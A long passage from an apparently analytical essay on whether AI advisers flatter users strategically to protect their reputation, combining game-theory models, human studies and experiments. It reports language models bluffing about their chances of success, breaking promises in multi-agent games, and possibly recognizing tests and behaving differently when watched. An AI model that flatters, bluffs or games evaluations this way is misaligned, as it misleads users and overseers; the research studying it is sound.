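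| The truth will come out tomorrow, in a year or never | No change, because even tomorrow is too late to matter | Most candid if it comes out tomorrow, because that embarrassment is easiest to imagine; pride preserves some candour even if it never does | Candid if tomorrow; candid if in a year only when patient and still working with the founder; flatters if never |
| The founder is influential | No change, unless influential people expect more praise | More eager to please, because the meeting feels important | More candid about flaws that will surface and more flattering about those that won't, because the founder's opinion is worth more |
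| Founders compare notes | No change; tells each founder what that founder likes, even if the advice conflicts | More consistent, because they imagine the founders talking | More consistent and more candid, because one exposed lie damages several relationships |
| Nobody is watching, and nobody can trace the assessment to the adviser | No flattery, because there is nobody to please | Keeps to whatever standards they are proud of, but may spare the feelings of an imagined founder | No flattery and little effort, because neither can affect anyone's opinion |

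An unwatched assessment can reveal the human-like adviser's pride, but it doesn't distinguish the calculating adviser from the short-sighted one, because both stop flattering when there is nobody to impress. Each of the other changes should affect the calculating adviser but leave the short-sighted one mostly unchanged.

Economists have often studied how people behave in the last round of a game, but the results are hard to interpret. Someone who stops cooperating at the end may have cooperated only for the sake of the future, or may expect the other player to stop. Reuben and Suetens (2011) avoided this problem in *Revisiting strategic versus non-strategic cooperation*. Pairs of volunteers played a game in which each player earned more by cheating, but both earned more if both cooperated than if both cheated. After every round there was a 60% chance of another. Before learning whether a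 round was the last, players stated what they would do if it was and what they would do if it wasn't. The player who moved second also gave separate answers for a partner who cooperated and one who cheated, so they didn't have to guess what their partner would do.

In 33% of cases, the second player chose to repay cooperation while the game continued but cheat in the last round. In only 6% of cases did the second player choose to repay cooperation in both situations, and in 44% they chose to cheat in both. Most of the cooperation was therefore aimed at future gains, although an observer who saw only the earlier rounds could not have known this. Only 30 participants played second in this part of the experiment, so the method is more useful than the percentages. A researcher can apply the method to an AI adviser by giving the same plan to fresh copies of a model and changing only the sentence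 about future meetings.

Announcing that a meeting is the last would not change every calculating adviser's behaviour. An adviser who wants only the founder's business has nothing to lose if the founder discovers a lie after that meeting. But one who wants the founder's admiration for its own sake still has a reason not to lie, because the founder may find out later and think less of them, even though the two will never meet again.

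The date of discovery also matters only in relation to the end of the contract. Suppose a flaw is certain to surface just before the meeting twelve months from now. If the contract ends in month eleven, an adviser who wants only to keep the founder's business will flatter. If it ends in month twenty, nine meetings remain after discovery. Using the earlier figures, the adviser gains 3 points from a compliment but loses 5 at each of those meetings. With γ at 0.9, the losses are equivalent to about 8.7 points today, so the adviser will be candid. Changing the contract's end date does not affect the short-sighted adviser.

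*Diminished Social Motivation Negatively Impacts Reputation Management* (Chevallier, Molesworth and Happé, 2012) reports an experiment in which adolescents rated drawings on a seven-point scale. A second experimenter then said she had made one of the drawings and asked for another rating. Typically developing participants raised their scores for that drawing by about one point, while their ratings of a drawing she didn't claim stayed the same. Autistic participants showed no reliable increase. Because the first rating provided a baseline, the researchers could measure flattery without deciding how good the drawing was. The same approach could help measure flattery about business plans, where it is often unclear what an honest adviser would say.

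People sometimes flatter someone who isn't present. In *Face Culture and Prosocial Value Conflict*, Sun, Du and Cui (2026) asked Chinese children aged four to eleven to judge a bad painting. When the artist was present and visibly sad, 75.3% called it good, compared with 17.2% when the artist was absent and indifferent. Compared with the absent, indifferent condition, the odds of a white lie were about eight times as high when the artist was absent but reportedly sad, and 2.7 times as high when the artist was present but indifferent. This fits the human-like adviser, who responds to imagined reactions, but the researchers point out that the children may just have followed a rule such as "if someone is sad, be nice".

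### What a single reply cannot show

Some forms of reputation management can't be detected in a single reply, because each reply is reasonable on its own. In Sobel's model, for example, an adviser is honest about small matters to earn trust for a large lie. To detect this strategy, a researcher would have to follow one adviser through many decisions and compare how much it flatters at low and high stakes. Both kinds of flatterer may offer more praise when a decision is large, but only the one managing its reputation should almost never flatter on small decisions.

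Even a long record can mislead if it stops too early. *M3-BENCH* (2026) describes a ten-round game between two AI agents who both knew when it would end. Their play looked cooperative until a defection in round ten, although the stated reasoning had grown steadily more self-interested. The first round can be just as unrepresentative. In *When Agents Lie* (2026), a Claude model broke its commitments in every first round of one game but in only 6% of second rounds. In another game, a GPT model's rate of broken commitments rose from 10% to over 30% within a few rounds.

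An adviser can also build a reputation for honesty by admitting faults. Saying "I misjudged your logo last month" does the adviser little harm and makes their next forecast more believable. Some honest people talk like this too, so a test should look at which mistakes the adviser admits. A researcher could let an adviser discover several of their own past errors, both trivial and serious, including some the founder is bound to notice and some that will stay hidden. An honest adviser would admit the serious ones first, while a calculating one would admit the trivial ones and those about to surface, preferably just before asking the founder to trust them with something bigger.

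An adviser's choice of whom to advise is harder to interpret. Both kinds of flatterer have reason to prefer founders who admire them, but the short-sighted adviser cares only about who will be pleasant today. A calculating adviser might spend months on a bad-tempered founder whose eventual praise would influence others, and avoid a cheerful one who checks every forecast. Most chatbots cannot choose their users, but they can encourage some people to return and tell others to ask somebody else. A researcher could record when an adviser recommends a second opinion. Recommending one for difficult questions is good practice, but an adviser who does so except when it would expose their own mistake is probably protecting their reputation.

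An adviser can also influence the standard the founder judges them by. After several failed forecasts, the adviser might suggest that good advice should help a founder think clearly, and that nobody can predict sales anyway. Both claims are defensible, and a test of factual agreement would not count either as flattery. A researcher could test for this behaviour by asking the adviser to write a scorecard for advisers, showing them their own results, and then asking for a new scorecard. An honest adviser might revise the scorecard for good reasons, but the revisions should not consistently favour what the adviser does well. Giving different advisers false results at random would show whether each one shifts the standard in their own favour.

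### A test with four cells

A test that changes only one circumstance at a time can fail to detect a planner, a calculating adviser who values the founder's opinion only while they continue to meet. A planner has a reason to be candid only if the two will deal with each other again and the founder can discover the truth. If either condition is missing, changing the other does not give the planner a reason to be candid.

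A better test varies both whether the adviser will deal with the founder again and whether the founder will learn the cause of any losses. Each adviser receives the same flawed plans, and each plan comes in four versions that differ only in two sentences. According to one, the adviser will either keep meeting the founder every month or soon move abroad and never deal with the founder or the founder's friends again. According to the other, either an accountant will trace any losses to their cause and tell the founder, or the losses will be mixed with those of other ventures and nobody will learn the cause. Each plan loses the same amount of money in all four versions, so the founder needs the warning equally in each.

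The following flattery rates are invented to illustrate the possible patterns:

| | Further dealings, truth can be discovered | Further dealings, truth stays hidden | Last meeting, truth can be discovered | Last meeting, truth stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted flatterer | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Planner | 20% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Honest adviser | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

The possibility of discovery reduces the planner's flattery by 40 percentage points when the meetings continue and has no effect when they end. The difference between these two effects indicates planning. It is zero for the short-sighted flatterer and the honest adviser, who differ only in how much they flatter overall. A benchmark that averaged the four conditions would give the planner 50% and the short-sighted flatterer 60%, so the planner would only look slightly less sycophantic.

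With 100 plans in each cell, the planner's difference of 40 points would have a standard error of about 9, so it would be unlikely to arise by chance. A weaker planner who flattered 50% of the time in the first cell would show a difference of only 10 points, and a researcher would need nearly 400 plans per cell to reduce the standard error to 5. Mixed motives would also shrink the difference. An adviser who behaved like the planner on half the plans and like the short-sighted flatterer on the rest would flatter 40% of the time in the first cell.

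The human-like adviser would probably be more candid whenever the founder could discover the truth, even at the last meeting, because imagining the discovery is unpleasant in the moment. A calculating adviser who wants admiration for its own sake could behave the same way. Cases where the truth stays hidden might help separate the two, because a human-like adviser who took pride in candour would still be fairly candid there. This test wouldn't work if the human-like adviser took pride in having happy clients instead.

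Expecting further dealings could also increase flattery when the truth stays hidden. Chevallier and colleagues cite an experiment by Fu and Lee in which six-year-olds raised their ratings of a drawing more for people they were likely to meet again. A compliment about a drawing is hard to expose as a lie because it is a matter of taste, and the goodwill it earns is more useful if the child will meet the person again. A planner's rate in the second cell might therefore be above 60%. This would make the planner easier to detect, but only if the researcher separated hidden flaws from discoverable ones.

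### Other explanations for the same pattern

A planner that expects the founder to discover a flaw behaves almost like an honest adviser. In the invented figures, the two are only 10 points apart in the first cell, and a more patient planner might flatter no more than the honest adviser does. Ordinary sycophancy benchmarks make the two even harder to tell apart because they favour questions with known answers, on which a user could easily catch a lie. To identify the planner, a researcher needs flaws that the researcher knows about but the adviser believes the founder will never discover.

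Concern for the founder can resemble concern for one's own reputation. In their second experiment, Sun and colleagues told some of the children that the artist was about to enter a competition, and that criticism would hurt but leave time to improve the painting. Across conditions, 11.9% to 34.5% of children told a white lie, compared with 75.3% for the sad artist. These rates are not strictly comparable, because the children were older on average and the paintings were different. But the children had nothing to gain from the artist's success, and the older ones lied less. A model that becomes more candid when a founder still has time to change the plan may likewise be responding to the founder's future interests, so the harm has to stay the same in all four cells.

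A model may also imitate how people in its training text treat those they will meet again, without calculating any benefit to itself. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) had language models contribute tokens to a shared pot. The largest model, with 32 billion parameters, gave more when the game had no fixed end than when it did. Yet when the prompt announced the last round, the model nearly always gave its usual amount. Teo concludes that it had learned to associate open-ended games with cooperation and was not reasoning backwards from the end. Another possible explanation is that the model was not inclined to cheat. Teo cites another benchmark in which more capable models did defect in the last round, but imitation could explain that too, since many texts describe people doing so.

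A better test is to vary whether the contract ends just before or just after a flaw surfaces. A model that imitates people in long relationships should respond to phrases such as "we have worked together for years". A planner's response should depend on whether the contract ends in month eleven or month twenty, even if the rest of the prompt is equally friendly. Researchers should also check whether the response changes when less is at stake. Arghal and colleagues told a model how much to value the present, and found that this affected its bluffing in much the same way whether its reputation was fragile or secure. Their theory predicts that effect only when the reputation is fragile, so a model can be sensitive to the future without planning well.

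A sentence about future meetings may also change what the model assumes about the founder. *Social Priors* (2026) found that a model assumed the user was seeking validation on 27% of 300 advice questions, while copies trained on documents that described AI users did so on 10 to 17%. If the model assumes that a founder who comes back every month is lonely or insecure, it may offer more praise for that reason alone. A researcher could check for this by asking separate copies of the model what they assume about the founder in each cell.

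A model's stated reasons are not enough to tell the two kinds apart. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) quotes an OpenAI model playing a game that had a 75% chance of ending after each round. The model mentioned this figure and then decided to keep cooperating to build trust. A model can mention the horizon even when it has no effect on the decision, and could presumably also use it without saying so.

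A flat row at 60% doesn't prove that an adviser has short-sighted goals either, because the adviser may have long-term goals but plan badly. The researcher can test this by adding the missing reasoning to the prompt, for instance that the founder will discover the flaw in March, conclude that the adviser lied, and stop coming. If flattery then falls only in the first cell, the problem was probably poor planning. If it doesn't change, short-sighted goals become more likely, though a habit strong enough to override the adviser's goals would produce the same result.

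Finally, a model may recognize the test. "Nobody will ever find out" is odd in a request for business advice, and a model that suspects a researcher is reading has no reason to believe it. A planner that cares about the researcher's opinion then expects further dealings and possible discovery in every cell, so it flatters 20% of the time in all four. The result looks like an honest adviser who is slightly too kind. Asking the model whether it suspects a test would not help much, since a planner could have reasons to say no. A researcher could instead look for real conversations in which contracts happen to end or records happen to disappear. However, founders in those situations may differ in other ways, and somebody would still have to find out which plans were flawed.

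## Whether people tire of flattery

A calculating adviser flatters for as long as it benefits from doing so. In the earlier example, the adviser gained 10 points a meeting from flattery, against 7 for candour, until the founder saw through it and the gain dropped to 2. The example relies on the assumption that praise is as welcome at the fortieth meeting as at the first. Researchers have begun to test this assumption by giving people flattering AI assistants and asking for their opinions of the assistants.

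### After one conversation

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct test of whether flattery is popular, with three experiments involving 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being someone whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong in a quarrel, then read a reply that either took their side or told them they were at fault. In the third, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own with an AI for eight turns.

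Participants who were flattered rated the replies 9 to 15% higher in quality than participants who were criticized, trusted the source 6 to 9% more, and were 13% more willing to return to it. They also felt 25 to 62% more in the right and were 10 to 28% less willing to apologize or make amends.

These figures probably overstate what an adviser gains by flattering. In the preprint of the same name, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain that they instructed the critical assistant in the live chats to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". A tactful adviser who asks about missing customers is much easier to like than that assistant. The researchers did not include a neutral assistant for comparison because they had found that people often read neutral replies as approval.

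### After three weeks

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, added a neutral assistant and a longer period. They ran five studies with 3,075 people and registered their hypotheses in advance. Every assistant was a version of GPT-4o. The sycophantic one supported whatever the user thought. The neutral one's replies went through a second pass that removed validating phrases. Two studies also included a challenging assistant, which pointed out flaws in the user's reasoning.

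The first study asked 228 people what support they wanted from either someone close to them or an AI when they needed advice. In the second, 391 people discussed a personal problem with either the sycophantic or the neutral assistant and rated the support they got. The table gives the differences as Cohen's *d*, which expresses them in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

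| Kind of support | Wanted more from a close person than from an AI | Received more from the sycophantic assistant than from the neutral one |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional (understanding, care) | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| Esteem (validation, recognition of strengths) | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Certainty about what to do | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| Information and new perspectives | no reliable difference | no reliable difference |

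The sycophantic assistant therefore gave people what they usually look for in friends, and its advice seemed no more informative. In the third study, 592 people had one such conversation and then thought about discussing the same problem with a friend, relative or partner. Those who talked to the sycophantic assistant expected to have to work harder to make that person understand them (*d* = 0.18) and felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough (*d* = 0.26).

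In the fourth study, which lasted three weeks, Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,364 people to one of the three assistants or to none. Those with an assistant had twelve conversations of at least seven turns each. The topics involved questionable choices, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so that agreement could do some harm.

People did not tire of the sycophantic assistant in that time. They consistently found it more helpful than the other two, felt better after talking to it and were more inclined to follow its advice. Most of these ratings stayed flat or slipped slightly, and only the feeling that the assistant understood them grew. That feeling also grew with the neutral assistant, but more slowly and from a lower start.

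The effects outside the conversations were small. People usually prefer to take personal problems to friends and family, and the sycophantic assistant weakened that preference by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale compared with the neutral one (*d* = 0.19). The shift appeared early and lasted. Satisfaction with real-world social interactions was 5.51 out of 7 in the sycophantic group and 5.70 in the neutral group (*d* = 0.20), although both groups spent about the same amount of time with other people. The researchers had listed satisfaction as an exploratory measure, so this result needs to be replicated.

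They think the comparison with friends explains it. In the neutral group, people felt better understood by other humans than by the assistant, by 0.56 points. In the sycophantic group the difference was only 0.13 points, although participants did not feel less understood by their friends than before.

If praise makes the founder's other confidants seem demanding by comparison, a compliment today also makes the founder more likely to meet with the adviser next month. This would give a calculating adviser an extra reason to flatter, which the earlier formula leaves out. A patient adviser would value that future meeting more than an impatient one would.

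In the fifth study, a separate group of 500 people tried all three assistants, unlabelled and in random order, and chose one to continue with. The sycophantic assistant was chosen by 54.6% of them, compared with the third expected by chance, and the rest chose an assistant that did not flatter them. Those who chose the sycophantic assistant tended to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say that their choice gave the most useful advice. Each trial lasted only three turns, so the choices reflect first impressions.

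Two features of the three-week study limit what it can show about whether people tire of flattery. First, Ibrahim and colleagues paid participants and offered a $10 bonus for completing all twelve sessions. About 84% completed them, with similar rates for all three assistants, but this is weak evidence of who would have come back unpaid. Second, the assistants had no memory of earlier sessions. An assistant with memory could flatter more personally, but a user could also catch it contradicting its earlier praise.

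### Liking it less and wanting it more

A slightly longer experiment did find that people tire, though of warmth rather than agreement. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 British adults talk to a Llama model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers made the model colder or warmer in small steps by adjusting its internal activations. The warm versions joked, expressed emotions and took a personal interest in the user.

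In the first session, participants found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. About half of the change came from people losing interest in the warm versions and half from people getting used to the cold ones. Helpfulness ratings for warm and cold versions hardly differed at any stage. Participants liked moderate warmth more than either extreme. Kirk and colleagues conclude that ratings from single conversations overestimate how much people will like warmth later, which is an argument for training on delayed judgments.

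If praise faded in the same way, the adviser's gain from a compliment would fall from 3 points to about 1.1 by the twentieth meeting. With a one-in-ten chance of discovery, candour would be the better strategy once γ reached 0.70, instead of 0.86. But Kirk's participants had their twenty sessions over a month, while the founder would take almost two years to have as many. Nobody knows whether the fading depends on the number of conversations or on how close together they are.

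People stayed attached to the assistant even as they enjoyed it less. Sadness at the end of conversations grew over the month, especially with the warm versions, although most of the rise came in the last week, when participants were about to lose access. Warm versions also raised people's intention to seek AI companionship in future by about 6 points out of 100. Twenty-three percent of participants came to want the assistant more while liking it less. An adviser who wanted good ratings would therefore have much more reason to cut back on charm after a while than one who wanted return visits.

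Kirk and colleagues found that people felt less understood as the weeks went by, most of all with the warm versions, whereas Ibrahim's participants felt more understood. People may tire of warmth sooner than of agreement. The studies also differed in that Kirk's measure combined feeling understood with feeling connected, and some of Kirk's participants discussed government policy instead of their own lives. Memory probably doesn't explain the conflict, because letting Kirk's assistant remember earlier chats made no difference to how engaging, likeable or helpful participants found it.

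The studies that followed users for more than a month did not vary flattery or warmth. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, and tried to reach them again about a year later. Of the 439 who replied, 108 (about a quarter) had stopped using chatbots, but people who had lost interest may also have ignored the second survey.

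*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) shows how much an obligation to return can affect whether people keep using a chatbot. The researchers assigned some people to talk to a companion chatbot every day and others to play word games. Four weeks after the study ended, 62% of the game players had played again, but only 22% of the chatbot group had gone back to the chatbot. Six of the 65 people in the chatbot group were still using it.

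Return visits may also have little to do with flattery. In experiments from *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), sharing emotions with an AI once made people more likely to choose an AI over a person the next time. They made that choice immediately after the conversation, so the preference may not have lasted.

### Users who notice

A flatterer also loses its advantage if people see through it, and whether they do depends heavily on its style. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, Sun and Wang (2025) had 224 people discuss self-driving cars with an assistant that either moved toward their opinion or stayed balanced, and was either full of compliments or neutral in tone. When the complimentary assistant moved toward the user's opinion, people found it less authentic and trusted it less, but the same shift had the opposite effect when the assistant was neutral in tone.

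In a study by Cheng and colleagues, taking the user's side raised moral trust less when the reply sounded warm and human, which hints at the same effect. A planner that learned from such reactions would stop praising every question but keep agreeing with the user.

The flattered participants in Cheng's experiments often called their assistant "objective", "fair" or "honest". In the preprint, people praised the flattering and the critical assistant for objectivity about equally often. A single conversation about a personal quarrel evidently gives people few clues that the assistant would have agreed with anything they said.

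Over months, some users notice that a chatbot is flattering them. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) draws on 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum on ChatGPT, all from the second half of 2025. Users recognized stock compliments at the start of replies, noticed the model reversing itself when they rephrased a question, and compared its answers with those of other chatbots. One user who relied on ChatGPT for a startup deliberately proposed bad business ideas, and it approved them all.

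Many users who noticed the flattery kept using the model but told it to adopt a harsher persona or checked its answers elsewhere. Some lost trust in it. Others, particularly people who were isolated or dealing with trauma, valued the affirmation and sought it out.

Noshin and colleagues estimate from word counts that about 9.5% of the forum discussion expressed serious concern. The researchers had searched for posts about flattery, so this figure doesn't measure how many users notice it. Forum posts also can't show how many people quietly stopped using a chatbot. The posts do suggest that being caught flattering harms a chatbot less than it would harm a human adviser, since a user who is tired of compliments can ask the chatbot to be blunt and keep using it.

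### How people take candour

Flattery's advantage also depends on how badly candour goes, which people seem to overestimate. Levine and Cohen (2018), in *You can handle the truth*, asked some volunteers to be completely honest with everybody in their lives for three days. Others had to be kind, or just pay attention to how they communicated. According to Chicago Booth's *why we should teach people how lie*, people expected honesty to make them unhappier than the other two tasks and to strain their relationships. It was more pleasant and less harmful than they had predicted.

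In a laboratory experiment by the same researchers, people gave honest negative feedback to someone close to them, and the listeners took it better than the speakers had feared. In *You can't handle the truth!*, Dorison and Minson found that people make a similar error when they argue. Across four studies with 1,707 people, participants overestimated how threatened their opponents felt.

These experiments compare how candour turns out with how people feared it would, so they don't show that people welcome it more than praise. They do suggest that a human adviser will flatter more than self-interest justifies. An adviser who thinks a candid meeting is worth 5 points when it is really worth 7 will give up on candour too easily.

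The best evidence on candour over a longer period comes from couples. *Expressed and Perceived Honesty Benefits Relationships Even When Couples Are Not Accurate* (Le, Chee and colleagues, 2025) studied 214 couples who had been together for 15 years on average. Each partner privately wrote down something they wanted the other to change, then raised it on camera. Observers compared the two versions to judge how honest the speaker had been. These conversations left both partners in a worse mood than a chat about their day had. But when speakers felt they had been more honest, both partners were more satisfied with the relationship straight afterwards.

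Three months later, listeners whose partners had seemed more honest to the observers were also more satisfied. Each extra point on the seven-point honesty rating was associated with satisfaction about 6 points higher, on a scale with a standard deviation of 26. Most of the other three-month comparisons showed no clear association. The study is correlational, and the couples' satisfaction beforehand accounted for some of the later benefits. Unlike these couples, a founder and an adviser have known each other for much less than 15 years, and the founder can leave more easily.

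One of these results was that listeners who believed their partner had been honest felt better three months later, whether or not the partner's own account agreed. A related study, *How honesty shapes the personal and interpersonal benefits of gratitude* (Le et al., 2026), found that thanks did people more good when they thought their partner meant it. Praise probably works the same way. If so, the 10 points for a flattering meeting depend on the founder believing the praise, and a calculating adviser with a record of candour could get more out of an occasional compliment than a constant flatterer could.

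Le and Chopik (2025), in *Harnessing the benefits of honesty*, warn that needlessly hurtful truths, such as telling someone you dislike their gift, can damage a relationship. Chicago Booth's article gives the example of a colleague who asks about an ugly suit. Most people think you should tell him the truth the day before his presentation, when he can still change, but many would accept a lie once he is wearing it. Similarly, the founder can still act on the missing customers before the launch, but might forgive a comforting lie told after the launch.

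### Which of the adviser's numbers are measured

The gain from flattery has the most evidence behind it. If the 13% rise in willingness to return carried over directly, a flattering meeting would be worth about 7.9 points against 7 for a candid one, a gain of 0.9 instead of 3. With a one-in-ten chance of discovery, candour would then be the better strategy once γ reached about 0.64. This conversion is crude, because the 13% is a rise in ratings on a seven-point scale, not in business. The gain from agreement appears to last at least three weeks, while the gain from warmth appears to shrink within four.

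We can still only guess how people react when they discover that an assistant has flattered them. Cheng and colleagues told participants which kind of assistant they had used only after collecting their ratings. Ibrahim's participants discussed decisions that could go wrong, but nobody later showed them that the assistant's support had lost them a friend or harmed their health. The closest measurement comes from *Selective (dis)honesty*, in which people judged someone who had given feedback to two others. They trusted a person who was honest with both recipients more than someone who overpraised both or someone who overpraised only the recipient who took criticism badly. But these judges were onlookers who knew about the flattery and had not received any themselves.

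The chance of discovery is just as uncertain, and these two unknowns matter more than the gain that researchers have measured. Suppose the founder catches the adviser flattering but keeps coming and takes the compliments less seriously, so that later meetings are worth 6 points instead of 2. If the chance of discovery is one in ten, the adviser should be candid only if γ is at least 0.90. If later meetings are worth only 2 points and the chance of discovery is one in two, the threshold for γ falls to 0.26.

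Researchers could measure both numbers by giving some students a flattering assistant for their essays and others a candid one, paying nobody to return, and counting how many in each group still use it after getting their marks.

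## What current models do when future dealings matter

Researchers can use a game to set in advance how a user will react to being misled, then see how a language model responds. Arghal and colleagues did this with the Confidence Game, in which an AI agent earns a fee whenever a user trusts it with a task but can lose that trust by overstating its chances of success.

### How the game works

Suppose the founder needs two pieces of software, one now and one later. The founder can write each one alone, which always works but takes effort worth 0.50 points, or hire an AI agent for 0.10 points. Each working piece is worth 1 point. Writing a piece alone leaves the founder with 0.50 points, while hiring the agent leaves, on average, the agent's chance of success minus 0.10. The agent is the better choice if that chance is above 0.60.

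Only the agent knows its chance of success, which is 0.85 for an easy task and 0.15 for a hard one. It reports one of these two numbers, and the founder decides whether to hire it. The agent earns its fee even if it fails. A founder who doesn't hire the agent never learns how it would have done.

The founder does not know whether the agent is honest or strategic, or how able it is. A strategic agent reports whatever earns the most. Able agents find 80% of tasks easy, while less able agents find only 20% easy.

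In the second round, a strategic agent has no future dealings to consider, so it always claims a 0.85 chance of success. The founder knows this but will still hire it if enough of these claims are true. The founder needs odds of at least 1.8 to 1 that the task is easy, because at those odds the average chance of success is 0.60.

Honest reporting is not an equilibrium in the first round either. If the founder expected every agent to be honest, the founder would assume that every claim of 0.85 came from an easy task and attribute any failure to bad luck, since 15% of easy tasks fail. A strategic agent with a hard task would then claim 0.85, because it could collect the fee and fail without damaging its reputation for honesty. The founder's expectation would therefore be wrong.

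Now suppose the founder expects every strategic agent to bluff by claiming 0.85 on hard tasks too. The founder thinks there is a 50% chance that the agent is honest and a 70% chance that it is able. The odds that a high claim is true are then about 3.3 to 1, so the founder hires the agent. If it fails, the founder's belief in its honesty drops to 18%, and the odds that its next high claim is true drop to 1.3 to 1, too low to hire it again. If it succeeds, the founder becomes more confident of its ability (88%) but slightly less confident of its honesty (47%), because strategic agents make high claims more often.

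### When patience doesn't reduce bluffing

A failed bluff therefore costs this agent its next fee. Let *w* be the weight the agent gives to the present round and 1 − *w* the weight it gives to the next. Bluffing on a hard task gains the present fee and has an 85% chance of losing the next one, whereas an agent that admits the task is hard keeps the founder's trust. Bluffing every time pays if

w > 0.85 (1 − w), which means w > 0.46

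Arghal and colleagues call this the myopia threshold. It corresponds to a discount factor γ of about 1.18. The factor can exceed 1 because the second round can represent all later dealings, so it may count for more than the first.

The threshold applies only when the agent's reputation is fragile. If the founder were 90% sure of both the agent's honesty and its ability, one failure would not destroy that trust, and the agent would bluff on every hard task, however patient it was.

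Below the threshold, a fragile agent cannot bluff every time, because a failure would hurt it too much. It can't stop bluffing either, because the founder would then excuse every failure and bluffing would again carry no penalty. In equilibrium, it bluffs just often enough that one failure leaves the founder undecided about hiring it again. Given the founder's beliefs above, it bluffs on 47% of hard tasks. This rate depends only on the founder's beliefs, not on the agent's patience.

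Patience affects the founder's response instead. For the agent to be willing to bluff on some hard tasks and not others, both choices must be equally profitable. That requires the founder to forgive a failure with probability

1 − w / (0.85 (1 − w))

This is 4% when *w* is 0.45, 61% when it is 0.25 and 94% when it is 0.05. A very patient agent has so much to lose that even a 6% risk of losing the founder after a failure is enough to deter it from bluffing more. (With some other beliefs, the founder is undecided after an admission that the task is hard rather than after a failure, but the bluffing rate still doesn't depend on patience.)

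In older reputation models with a fixed chance of discovery, a more patient adviser had more reason to be candid. Here the founder adapts to the agent, which cancels that effect. A system's bluffing rate may therefore be a poor measure of its patience, even if the system plans perfectly.

### What a model did in the game

Arghal and colleagues had OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b play the agent. The prompt told the model that it was strategic and able and should maximize its weighted earnings over the two rounds. Before choosing a report, it had to estimate what each option would earn in this round and the next. The prompt also described a hypothetical user who updates beliefs by Bayes' rule, and the researchers calculated what that user would do.

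The experiment combined 25 sets of user beliefs with four values of *w* and collected 3,999 valid answers. The model bluffed on 56% of hard tasks, reporting high confidence when it had been told it would probably fail. It reported low confidence on fewer than 2% of easy tasks. The table shows how often it bluffed on hard tasks, with the theory's prediction in brackets.

| User's trust in the agent | w = 0.05 | w = 0.25 | w = 0.45 | w = 0.65 |
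|---|---|---|---|---|
| One failure would destroy it | 57% (57%) | 59% (57%) | 53% (57%) | 69% (100%) |
| It would survive a failure | 55% (100%) | 64% (100%) | 58% (100%) | 75% (100%) |
| Too low for any report to matter | 38% (none) | 50% (none) | 46% (none) | 53% (none) |

In the first row, bluffing stayed roughly level and then jumped somewhere between 0.45 and 0.65, as the theory predicts. But the model made the same jump in the second row, where failure had no penalty and it should have bluffed every time.

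The model's own estimates explain this behaviour. When the user was certain to hire it after a high report, the model estimated the chance of being hired at 68% on average. When its next fee was guaranteed, it expected to earn only 44% of that fee. It underestimated its standing and so protected a reputation that was in no danger. Its choices were sensible given these estimates. When they favoured one report over the other, it chose that report 95% of the time.

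The close match in the first row is partly a coincidence of averaging. Below the threshold, the theory's bluffing rate ranges from 14% to 93% depending on the set of beliefs, while the model's stayed between 52% and 62%. The model responded to the threshold but hardly adjusted to how much the user trusted it.

The model's bluffing also depended on the wording of the prompt. When the researchers asked only for a report, the model bluffed more as *w* rose but not as the user's trust in it rose. When they also asked it to predict the user's decision, the pattern reversed. Under another wording, it bluffed on 86% of hard tasks. An extra question should not change the priorities of a planner with stable goals, so the model was probably working out a strategy from whatever the prompt emphasized.

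In a further test, the model answered multiple-choice mathematics questions twice, once with a plain request for its confidence and once as an agent in the game. It was already overconfident outside the game, averaging 82% confidence and 73% accuracy. In the game, its confidence rose to 86% and its accuracy fell to 67%, which roughly doubled the gap. When it claimed at least 90% confidence, it was right 87% of the time outside the game and 74% inside it. Only part of the wider gap comes from inflated reports, because accuracy also fell, and the researchers could not explain why.

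Arghal and colleagues calculate that a user who took these reports at face value would lose 68% of the benefit an honest agent would bring. Most of that loss would remain even if the user knew exactly how often the model bluffed, because the user still couldn't tell from a high report which tasks were easy.

The experiment shows that the model can trade off a fee today against a fee tomorrow, though imperfectly. It doesn't show that the model wants either fee, because the prompt assigned it the role of a strategic agent and specified what to maximize and how much the future should count.

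### Promises over ten rounds

*When Agents Lie* follows models for longer, in games where they make promises to one another. Groups of five agents played ten rounds of each of six games. In every round, each agent wrote a private plan, publicly announced what it would do, and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Afterwards the agents saw what everyone had done and rated how much they trusted each of the others. The models were GPT-5.2, Llama-4-Maverick and Claude-Opus-4.6.

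In one game, diners split a restaurant bill, so each gains by ordering the expensive dish while the others order the cheap one. In another, a bar is fun only if fewer than half the group go. The table gives examples of how often agents broke their word when all five ran on the same model.

| Change over ten rounds | Model and game | Promises broken |
|---|---|---|
| Stays high | GPT in the restaurant | 90–100% throughout |
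| Stays high | Llama at the bar | 95–100% throughout |
| Falls fast | GPT paying into a shared pool | from at least 97% to 1% by the ninth round |
| Falls slowly | Llama in a team limited by its laziest member | from 72% to 10% |
| Falls slowly | Claude fishing in a shared lake | from 95% to 41% |
| Rises | GPT when one player must volunteer for a costly job | from 10% to over 33% |

No model was consistently honest or dishonest. Claude broke none of its promises in the team game but 62% in the volunteering game, and Llama's rate ranged from 10% to 99%. Averaging these rates into one honesty score per model would hide most of this variation.

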